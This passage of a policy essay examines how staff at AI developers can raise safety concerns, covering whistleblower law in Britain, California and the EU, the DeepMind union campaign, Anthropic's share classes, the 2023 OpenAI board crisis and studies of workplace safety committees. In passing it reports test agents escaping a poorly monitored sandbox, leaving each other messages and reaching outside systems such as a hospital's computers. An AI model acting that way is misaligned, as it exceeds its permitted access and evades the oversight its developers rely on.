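The people in the first and third rows know the most about the current models, but Google's concessions help them only after they resign.

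A promise not to enforce a clause is also weaker than deleting it. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) draws this distinction in its account of the dispute. An English court might well hold Google to a clear promise that a former employee had relied on, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out, and later managers might decide to enforce the clause. Google would lose very little by changing the old contracts if it doesn't intend to use the clause.

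By 9 November Liguori was encouraging others to follow her. She argued in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that the boundaries people perceive differ from the real ones. She may be right about the law in many cases, but it is a lot to ask people with financial commitments such as a mortgage to test those boundaries.

### What section 43J does

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it prohibits a protected disclosure. This applies even if the contract makes no exception for such disclosures, and the rest of the term remains in force.

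To qualify, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the failures on a statutory list. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations and danger to anybody's health or safety. A whistleblower can therefore report danger to people outside the workforce, whereas the British rules on consulting safety representatives mostly concern danger to workers.

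If a DeepMind engineer finds that a test agent has got into a hospital's computers and tells her employer, her report is very probably a protected disclosure, which no clause can forbid. If she writes in a newspaper that Google should not sell AI to armies, she is giving an opinion about a lawful contract, so section 43J probably doesn't help her and the clause still applies. Telling a newspaper about the hospital incident would fall between these cases, because the Act sets stricter conditions for public disclosures. The worker must usually have told her employer or a regulator first, or have a good reason for not doing so.

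A worker whose employer punishes her for a protected disclosure can go to an employment tribunal. Dismissal for that reason is automatically unfair, and compensation is uncapped.

One of the DeepMind employees doubted that Google could enforce the ban and thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Whatever the purpose, a contract that forbids all criticism and omits the statutory exception misleads anyone who reads it without a lawyer.

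Parliament has gone further on harassment and discrimination. From January 2027, any term, including a non-disparagement clause, will be void to the extent that it stops a worker from speaking about either, or about the employer's response. VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026) explains that the change will cover only agreements made after it takes effect, and that the government may still allow some exceptions. Someone who joins an AI developer that month will therefore be much freer to talk about harassment than about reckless testing. DeepMind's existing contracts won't change on either subject.

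### Protection in California, the EU and Washington

The laws elsewhere differ on who may speak, about what, and to whom. The American bill in the last row is a proposal that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025.

| Law | Who has protection | Subject of the report | Who may receive it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Court orders and legal fees |
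| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public under certain conditions | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

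SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its "covered employees" are mostly safety and security staff, so a product engineer who discovers a dangerous result may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects her, but mainly when she reports legal violations. SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers.

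Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than hers, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This could matter in a case like that of Balesni, Korbak and Wang, whom OpenAI says it fired for breaking its information policies. Who received the report would matter as much, because SB 53 does not protect reports to newspapers or outside researchers, however alarming.

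Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Staff may report to an authority without telling their employer first. They may go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. These protections help a developer's staff in Paris or Dublin far more than their colleagues in San Francisco, whose dismissals European courts would seldom hear, and they do not help staff in London.

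The American bill would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors and former staff, and employees could not sign its protections away. It remains a proposal, and it will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Dangers that break no law

The "Right to Warn" signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. SB 53 and the AI Act have since partly closed this gap.

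Running a hacking test without the usual monitoring was a poor decision, but it's hard to say which law it broke. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The engineer who saw the message board in May would have needed reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger on that scale, based on some agents leaving each other messages. Even the attack that followed came nowhere near the threshold.

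She would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had broken its own frontier safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a covered employee may report a breach of the act. Staff therefore have something to report if a developer writes "we will monitor every test" and then doesn't, but not if it writes only "we may consider monitoring". Vague frameworks make it harder for staff to get protection and for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments.

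The American bill handles the problem better because it would protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the conduct was legal. But the word "specific" excludes a researcher who believes that the whole industry is moving too fast. A court can consider whether a sandbox leaked and whether the person who reported it had grounds to think so, but it can't sensibly rule on whether AI development as a whole carries a 4% or a 15% risk of catastrophe. Legal protection for reports of danger will therefore probably never cover the researcher's belief about the industry, so the freedom to voice it depends on contracts and employers.

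A regulator may also be unable to act on a report of conduct that is dangerous but legal. The whistleblower can then apply pressure only by going public, which is when whistleblowers have the least protection. A developer could provide much of the missing protection by promising in a contract not to punish any safety report made in good faith to the board or a regulator, whether or not the conduct was illegal.

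### Secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to object to some disclosures. A leaked report could reveal methods of attack or how a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. An employee doing military work who reveals classified information may also commit a crime.

A developer could delete all its non-disparagement clauses without weakening its security, because confidentiality clauses already forbid engineers to publish attack methods or customers' data. Non-disparagement clauses add a ban on criticism, including criticism based on public information. For example, Liguori reveals no secret when she says that the Pentagon deal makes her ashamed of Google.

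Confidentiality clauses are the harder problem, because a convincing warning usually needs facts that those clauses may cover. An engineer who may say only that she is "concerned about monitoring" won't persuade many people. Sending the details to a regulator with secure facilities solves part of the problem, as does sending them to an independent organisation with technical expertise, which the "Right to Warn" letter proposed, provided the company has agreed to that organisation's role in advance. Britain has no single AI regulator, so an engineer in London would have to work out which of several bodies might understand her warning.

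Spider's Web objects instead that criticising her employer does not make an employee an impartial judge, and that she may misjudge the risk or lack context. That's true, but it is mainly a reason to investigate reports properly. The people running a reporting channel should be able to find out if she is wrong and tell her why. If she still goes public with a mistaken criticism, the company can answer her, and it has more information and more resources for dealing with the press.

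Leaks can make a company more secretive internally, and this harm deserves more attention. Anthropic has already narrowed access to its unredacted Risk Reports. If managers come to expect that any document might reach a newspaper, they will write less down and show it to fewer people, and the next engineer who sees something odd will have less to compare it with. This is a good reason not to treat publication as the normal route for raising concerns. Telling staff never to criticise the company doesn't solve the problem, since the people who leak to newspapers mostly do so anonymously.

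## Petitions, unions and employee votes

A company can replace one engineer who criticises it but would struggle to replace several hundred, particularly in a field where experienced researchers are scarce. Staff at AI developers have acted collectively through petitions, a union campaign at Google DeepMind and, once at OpenAI, a threat to resign together. Anthropic has created a class of shares that gives its employees a vote.

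### Petitions

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

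Staff have not managed to repeat that result.

| Petition | Demand | Signatures | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 | Google let the contract lapse and adopted its principles |
| Google and OpenAI staff, February 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Hundreds | Both companies signed Pentagon agreements with some limits on these uses |
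| Google staff, spring 2026 | Reject the classified Pentagon contract | More than 600 | Google went ahead |

The 2018 signatories made up nearly 5% of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that 600 employees opposed the Pentagon contract. They made up about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, which had more than doubled since 2018.

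Refusing had also become riskier. Mint reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to comparable contracts. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. By contrast, when Google gave up one contract in 2018, nobody threatened the rest of its business.

Even the success of 2018 didn't last, as Google quietly removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. Project Maven had continued without Google, and its technology has reportedly helped to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. A petition can win a decision, but it gives signatories no right to stop management from reversing it.

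All three petitions in the table concern what customers do with a finished model. Meeting every demand would not have prevented Google from letting a badly monitored test agent onto the internet. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition of July 2026, came closer to internal safety rules because it concerned the speed of AI development. But a company can always reply that slowing down achieves little if its competitors don't. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access to its systems and staff) even if other companies do not, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a small exception.

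Petitions also work best for demands that fit in a sentence, such as "cancel the contract". A rule on who may restart a training run needs drafting, exceptions and revision, so staff need somebody who can keep negotiating after they submit the petition.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind campaign began when Alphabet dropped its pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. In early May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them jointly for DeepMind's London staff.

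Only Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted on the request, and 98% backed it. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters. If 150 people had voted, for example, 147 would have been in favour, or about one in seven of the roughly 1,000 employees concerned. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true of the staff as a whole.

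On 19 May Google declined the request and offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Staff felt that nobody took them seriously in the talks. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had sent human resources and labour relations people, who treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesperson replied that the company had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't.

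On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides disputes over union recognition. Staff have not yet voted. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the ballot would take place "soon", but gave no date.

A third union, Prospect, is recruiting at Google. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let Prospect meet staff in its British offices, where it employs more than 7,000 people. Since 30 October, British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and an employer that keeps refusing can be fined up to £500,000. The agreement covers only access and does not require Google to bargain with Prospect. Prospect hopes to sign up enough members to seek recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces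 AI into its own workplace.

### How a union wins recognition

The official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the procedure for applications that the CAC receives from 30 October 2026.

1. The union writes to the employer and names the "bargaining unit", the group of workers it wants to represent. The employer has 10 working days to reply.
2. If the employer refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days, or longer if they agree.
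3. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC. At least 10% of the unit must already belong to the union. Within five working days, the employer must give the CAC a list of everyone in the unit. A panel of three then has 10 working days to accept or reject the application.
4. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the boundaries of the unit. Otherwise the panel decides, giving priority to a unit that is compatible with effective management.
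5. If most of the unit are members, the panel normally declares the union recognised without a ballot. In other cases, an independent body runs a secret ballot.
6. The union wins if a majority of those who vote support it. The employer and the union then negotiate a procedure for bargaining. If they can't agree on one, the CAC imposes a procedure that a court can enforce.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win recognition. Previously, a union also had to show at the start that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, and at least 40% of the whole unit had to vote for it in the ballot. DeepMind's unit has about 1,200 people on Steinhorn's figures, so the union would have needed at least 480 votes in favour under the old rules. Under the new rules, if only 400 people vote, 201 votes in favour are enough. The unions applied 13 days after the new rules took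 effect.

Google is also less able to influence the outcome. Only people who were in the unit on the day of the application can vote, so new hires can't dilute the union's support. Neither side may threaten workers or pay them for their votes. The CAC can act against such practices without having to find that they affected anyone's vote, and it can declare the union recognised if the employer defies its orders.

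An agreement between Google and Prospect, the more moderate union, could in principle block applications from the others, because the CAC can't accept an application if another independent union already has the right to bargain for even one worker in the unit. Google has not recognised Prospect and has given no public sign that it will.

If every stage took its full standard time and the panel granted no extensions, DeepMind staff would vote by about the end of February 2027. Some cases take much longer. In May 2025 the CWU applied to represent staff at one Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) ended the case without recognition more than a year later.

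The union could also lose. In November 2026 the British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognition, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Turnout was 93.2%, so apathy doesn't explain the defeat. Union members are the people most likely to support a union, so the 98% at DeepMind is weak evidence of how other staff would vote. A union that loses a CAC ballot can't apply again for the same unit for three years.

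### What a recognised union could bargain over

Google argues that staff could negotiate only over pay, hours and holiday, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* also describes business strategy and corporate governance as outside the scope of bargaining. Google is right about the legal minimum. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holiday, plus any other matter both sides agree to bargain over, so Google can refuse a union request to negotiate over anything else.

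The DeepMind campaigners want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI and to restore the old pledge, demands that concern Google's customers and products. They also want an independent ethics body, which is a matter of corporate governance, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. This last demand is closest to ordinary bargaining because it concerns what employees' contracts oblige them to do.

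If DeepMind staff ever strike, their legal protection may depend on what they demand. In Britain, a union has legal protection for a strike only in a "trade dispute", which must mainly concern subjects such as terms of employment, the allocation of work or discipline. In 1977, a union at the BBC threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because it decided that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, thought the union could have had a trade dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. On that reasoning, a strike to end the Pentagon contract would risk an injunction, and a strike for a moral-refusal clause would be more likely to qualify as a trade dispute.

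So far, the campaign has said very little about internal safety rules. Depending on its remit, the proposed ethics body could review the rules on dangerous tests or spend all its time on military contracts. In their 12 November email to colleagues, the organisers asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", which is broad enough to include safety rules but isn't yet a proposal.

A recognised union could start by bargaining over on-call rotas, because they concern working hours. It could negotiate how many nights in a row an engineer has to answer alerts and how much rest she gets afterwards. It could also appoint safety representatives, though their legal rights mostly concern danger to staff.

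Recognition would also give a union some rights to information. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that a union can ask for information it needs for bargaining and, if the employer refuses, can ask the CAC to order disclosure. This right covers only the subjects on which the employer recognises the union. A union that bargains only over pay could probably get salary data but not the safety case for a hacking test, so widening the scope of bargaining could give staff access to more information as well as more to negotiate over.

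### Unions at American developers

American law lets unions address a wider range of subjects but excludes more people. The National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover supervisors, a category that includes anyone with the authority to assign, direct or discipline other workers using their own judgement. Some team leaders at AI developers would therefore have no right to union representation.

The courts have also excluded managerial employees, who make the employer's policies and put them into effect. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court placed a university's full-time professors in this category because they effectively decided its courses, grading and admissions standards. It distinguished them from professionals who carry out the projects their employer assigns. Most AI researchers would probably count as such professionals and keep their right to organise, but staff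 who write company-wide safety rules have a weaker claim to that right.

If a company avoids the ban on company-dominated committees by giving the final decision on safety rules to a committee with a worker majority, it could then argue under *Yeshiva* that the workers on that committee have become managers. Those workers might then lose their right to a union.

*NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) is the leading case on which subjects an employer must bargain over. These "mandatory" subjects are wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. Other lawful subjects are "permissive", meaning that either side may raise them but neither may hold up an agreement over them.

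Google's choice of customers and the release date of a model are almost certainly permissive subjects of bargaining. Work rules that an employer enforces through discipline are usually mandatory subjects. An American union could therefore probably insist on discussing the penalty for giving a test agent unauthorised internet access. It would have a weaker case for discussing the approval procedure, and hardly any for discussing whether to run the test at all.

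The Act also protects workers without a union who act together to improve their working conditions. It may not cover a petition about a military customer, and it often doesn't cover a sit-in. Google fired American employees in 2024 after protests and sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in HR NEWS.

### Who votes at Anthropic

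Anthropic's employees have a vote without needing union recognition. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe the company's five classes of shares, based on its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
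| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Limited matters" |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders control | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Anthropic's founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all public investors in an ordinary shareholder vote. Employees who own Class A shares can also vote, but only as part of the other 49.9%.

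The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can replace the directors who make up most of the board, and they can dismiss him.

The Class E shares carry no right to dividends or any other financial return. NDTV Profit doesn't name the "limited matters" on which they vote, and other press reports describe the shares as tie-breakers. thezvi claims that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which hints at the shares' importance.

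If that is right and the founders need employees' votes to weaken the Trust, staff have a veto. But it would matter only when the founders and the Trust disagreed. If both wanted to release a model that most employees thought dangerous, the Class E shares would not let them stop the release.

The Trust's own value for safety is also uncertain. thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and expects it to run the company once enough founders have left. The Trust does have one direct safety role, as Anthropic requires its approval for some Risk Reports. Press accounts of Class E don't describe any comparable employee vote on a risk report or an internal safety rule.

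### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its staff together overruled the nonprofit board that was supposed to restrain him. The board controlled the company and had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission before profit. On 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Over the next few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They demanded that the whole board resign and Altman return. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

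Critics of the letter think employees signed it to protect their money. Investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In the critics' view, staff used their power to remove the only people who could put safety ahead of revenue, before hearing the board's evidence.

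Supporters answer that the board gave staff no evidence to consider, dismissed a popular chief executive without a convincing explanation, and seemed to have no plan for keeping the company together. They add that if everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same technology without a nonprofit board. According to OpenAI's summary of a later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If so, safety was not at issue and the staff did not vote against it.

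Some people strongly concerned about safety also sided with Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted as a director to dismiss him, then signed the letter. Jan Leike, who led work with Sutskever on controlling future AI systems, publicly called on the board to resign. Six months later Leike left OpenAI, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The letter doesn't show which motive was stronger. Almost everyone signed, so employees who had a lot of equity can't be compared with those who had little. Colleagues could also see who had signed, and anyone who didn't sign risked being left at a nearly empty company. A secret ballot after both sides had presented their evidence would have been a much better test of what staff believed.

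Still, the episode is a warning for Anthropic. If thezvi is right about the share structure, the founders and employees can together overrule an independent body, as Altman and his staff did at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees would probably have more time and information than OpenAI's did that weekend. They would also have more money at stake.

### What shares do to a vote

In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years at the company sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The cap affected only people holding more than $10 million in shares. The company was then worth $61.5 billion, a small fraction of its value when it listed.

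Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares expects a safety delay to cut the share price by 5%. The delay would cost her $500,000, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster would go almost entirely to other people.

How much this influences her depends on the kind of vote. In a secret ballot of 1,000 people, she might have a 1-in-200 chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting for the delay would then cost her $2,500 on average, and she may well vote according to her conscience. On a committee of eight, her vote could be decisive perhaps a quarter of the time, which raises the expected cost to $125,000. Equity is therefore probably a bigger problem when a few elected representatives vote than when the whole workforce votes by secret ballot.

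People don't always vote so calmly, though. A campaign can persuade a thousand shareholders that a delay threatens their wealth, and they may then vote as a group to protect it. Giving the money away doesn't entirely remove the conflict either. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but the charities will also get more if the share price rises.

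A developer could reduce the problem by paying elected safety representatives in cash during their term. This wouldn't help with open letters, because anyone can organise one quickly.

Equity also makes unions harder to form. Steinhorn attributes the small role of unions in technology partly to good pay and stock options, and cites American figures that put unionisation at 3.7% in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 10% across other industries. Staff whose wealth grows with the company have less to gain from negotiating pay. At DeepMind, anger over military work has given staff a reason besides pay to join a union.

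### Staff leverage when AI agents do more of the work

Petitions and unions ultimately depend on the possibility that staff will stop working or leave. Computer Weekly reports that some DeepMind employees were considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, concluded that petitions were not enough and told an interviewer, "We should have gone on strike this year."

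DeepMind staff probably have a lot of leverage now. Two employees who support the union told Steinhorn that the company would struggle to replace its researchers and worries about losing them. Liguori argues that no developer can withstand a strike, because people must continuously maintain models such as Gemini and Claude. These are campaigners' views, published in a newsletter by The Worker Agency, which is sympathetic to them. But in 2023 OpenAI's board gave way within days when the company's staff threatened to leave, which is good evidence that staff had leverage then.

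The same DeepMind employees want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. They have reason to hurry, since thezvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would do the work of improving AI systems.

In a simple model, suppose 600 of a developer's 1,000 staff strike, and the work people do is spread evenly across all 1,000. If people do 90% of the development work and AI agents do the rest, the strike stops 54% of it. If people do only 30%, the strike stops 18%, and management may decide to wait for it to end. British law prevents employment agencies from supplying temporary workers to cover for strikers, but it does not address running more AI agents.

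This model may understate the power of the people who remain. If agents wrote all the code but a person still had to approve every dangerous training run, 20 approvers alone could halt development by striking. Their power would depend entirely on the rule that requires their approval. Under a management-led model, executives could change that rule during the strike and would face great commercial pressure to do so. If they did, the public would lose a safeguard because of a dispute that might have been about pay.

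A requirement for human approval is therefore worth much more to staff if management can't remove it alone. Employees are in the best position to negotiate such a guarantee while the company still needs most of them. If the DeepMind unions win recognition through the CAC, Google can't apply to end it for three years. By then, AI agents may be doing much more of the work, so a promise staff obtained in 2027 could be worth more than a threat to strike.

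## Whether participatory models work better than management-led ones

Staff at AI developers may not keep their bargaining power for long, so it matters whether they should use it to seek a say in safety rules. Nobody has compared the safety records of AI developers that give staff shared control of these rules and developers that don't, because hardly any do. The evidence comes mostly from factories, mines and hospitals, plus one workshop at a small AI company. It favours giving workers some role, though less strongly than supporters often claim.

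### Why the safer workplace can look more dangerous

Most studies of workplace safety count reported injuries, but workers don't report every injury. Suppose management alone runs safety at one factory, where 50 people get hurt in a year and 60% of them report it, so the records show 30 injuries. At a second factory, which has elected safety representatives, 40 people get hurt and 90% report it, so the records show 36. Based on the records, the second factory would look 20% more dangerous, although it had 20% fewer injuries. It would look safer only if fewer than 75% of its injured workers reported their injuries.

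This distortion, called reporting bias, probably makes participation look worse than it is, because workers with a representative's support have less to fear from reporting injuries. It can also make a management programme look better than it is. If the first factory began paying a bonus for every month without an injury, and the share of its 50 injured workers who reported fell from 60% to 40%, recorded injuries would fall from 30 to 20 even though the same number of people were hurt.

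In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson describes a study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A second researcher, who did not know the rates, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses in the units with high recorded rates tended to talk openly about mistakes, while nurses in some of the units with low rates feared blame. The better-led units probably had higher recorded rates because their staff hid fewer errors. Eight units are too few to show how large this effect usually is, but the link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits at American companies is consistent with this explanation.

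### Safety committees in British factories

Supporters of worker participation in Britain have long claimed that union safety committees halve the injury rate. The claim goes back to a 1995 paper by Reilly, Paci and Holl. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* used a 1990 national workplace survey to group 432 private manufacturing plants by how they handled safety, then estimated their injury rates, controlling for size, industry, region and workforce composition.

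Reilly and his co-authors estimated 10.6 injuries a year per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone, and 4.9, or 54% fewer, where unions appointed all the employee members of a dedicated safety committee. Injury rates were almost as low where committees had no union appointees, which weakens the case for citing the study as proof of what unions achieve. They concluded that the law should require committees in non-union workplaces too.

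Nine years later, *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004) repeated the analysis on the same survey and got very different numbers.

| Who deals with safety | Injuries per 1,000 employees, 1995 estimate | Injuries per 1,000 employees, 2004 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions appoint all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
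| Safety committee, unions appoint some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions appoint none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the reanalysis, the estimated benefit of a fully union-appointed committee shrank from 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees to 0.6 fewer, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. Nichols and colleagues attribute the change to the original study's design. It used 42 variables to explain injuries at 432 plants, so some categories contained only about a dozen plants, and moving a few plants between categories could change the result. The 1995 article did not explain how plants were categorized in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the sorting exactly.

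They then grouped all seven kinds of joint arrangement together and compared them with management alone. In the 1990 data, plants with any joint arrangement had an estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees, against 3.4 under management alone. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a similar 1998 survey of 288 plants, the difference was 0.7 on a base of 16.3, well within the range of chance.

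Cause and effect may also run both ways. Dangerous work gives employees a reason to join a union, and in 1990 only unions had a legal right to demand a safety committee, so committees may have been most common where people were already getting hurt. *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) concluded that unions gravitate towards accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. Nichols and colleagues criticise Litwin for using unconventional statistics and only a fraction of the available cases.

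When Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for this problem in the 1998 data, they again found a large benefit from joint arrangements, with 26 injuries per 1,000 employees against 36. But both figures are far above the 16 per 1,000 that the survey recorded across manufacturing. The correction also used average pay to help predict which plants would have joint arrangements, and pay may itself be related to danger. Fenn and Ashby analysed all industries in the same survey and found more reported injuries and illnesses where unions and joint arrangements were present, possibly because workers there were more willing to report them.

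Nichols and colleagues concluded that employers should not leave safety to management alone, and that the data could not support anything more precise. The same three researchers reanalysed the 1990 survey with improved methods in *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Tasiran, Nichols and Walters, 2007), and more confidently found in favour of union input into committees and of having representatives. The later finding may be right, but a result that depends on the statistical method is a weak basis for choosing between kinds of committee.

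Policymakers relied on the original study before other researchers had checked it. In 1999 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw British safety policy, cited it for "over 50% fewer injuries", and the TUC, the national federation of unions, also relied on it in *The Union Effect*. The government also used it to support consulting employees directly, without representatives, which the study had not measured. According to Nichols and colleagues, the cost-benefit analysis behind the 1996 regulations used the study's estimate of a 33% reduction in injuries at plants with a representative but no committee, and assumed that direct consultation would do about as well.

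### Unions in American coal mines

The best evidence for a worker role comes from underground US coal mines. *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), by the Stanford law professor Alison Morantz, compares union and non-union mines from 1993 to 2010, using quarterly records from 2,635 mines, of which 355 had a union at some point. The comparison adjusts for each mine's size, age, productivity, location, mining method and past safety record.

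To deal with reporting bias, she separated injuries by how easily they could go unreported. A sore back that gets worse over several months may never be recorded, whereas an amputation probably will be, and a death is very hard to hide. She found that unions were associated with more minor injuries and fewer serious ones, which is what we would expect if union miners were safer but also reported more of their injuries.

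| Type of injury | How easily it goes unreported | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as strain that builds up over time | Very easily | 35% more |
| All injuries | Fairly easily | 15% more |
| Traumatic, such as fractures, burns and amputations | With difficulty | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | Hardly ever | 65% fewer |

The plausible range is 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is so wide because there were only 353 across all the mines in 18 years. When Morantz split the period into three, the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant for 2005 to 2010. The reduction in traumatic injuries appeared only in the larger half of the mines, and it was small and uncertain before 1999.

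None of this proves that the unions caused the difference. Following individual mines as they gained or lost a union would test this, but only about 6% did so, often during a closure or a change of owner. Union miners were also older on average, and people in the industry told Morantz that they were more experienced and better paid, but she had no data on age, experience or pay for individual mines. On the other hand, if the most dangerous mines are the most likely to unionise, as most researchers believe, her figures understate the unions' effect.

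If the effect is real, it's hard to say which of the union's activities produced it, because Morantz could observe only whether a mine had a union. The United Mine Workers had safety committees at individual mines that carried out their own inspections, accompanied government inspectors and trained miners. Under the union's national contract, the committees could also shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. A company that copied the inspections but left out the power to shut down a section would be guessing that the power had not mattered.

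### Worker directors and works councils

Morantz could not assign unions to mines at random, but a change in German law accidentally created something close to an experiment on worker directors. In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Older companies of the same size generally had to keep their worker directors. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before the cutoff with those founded shortly after.

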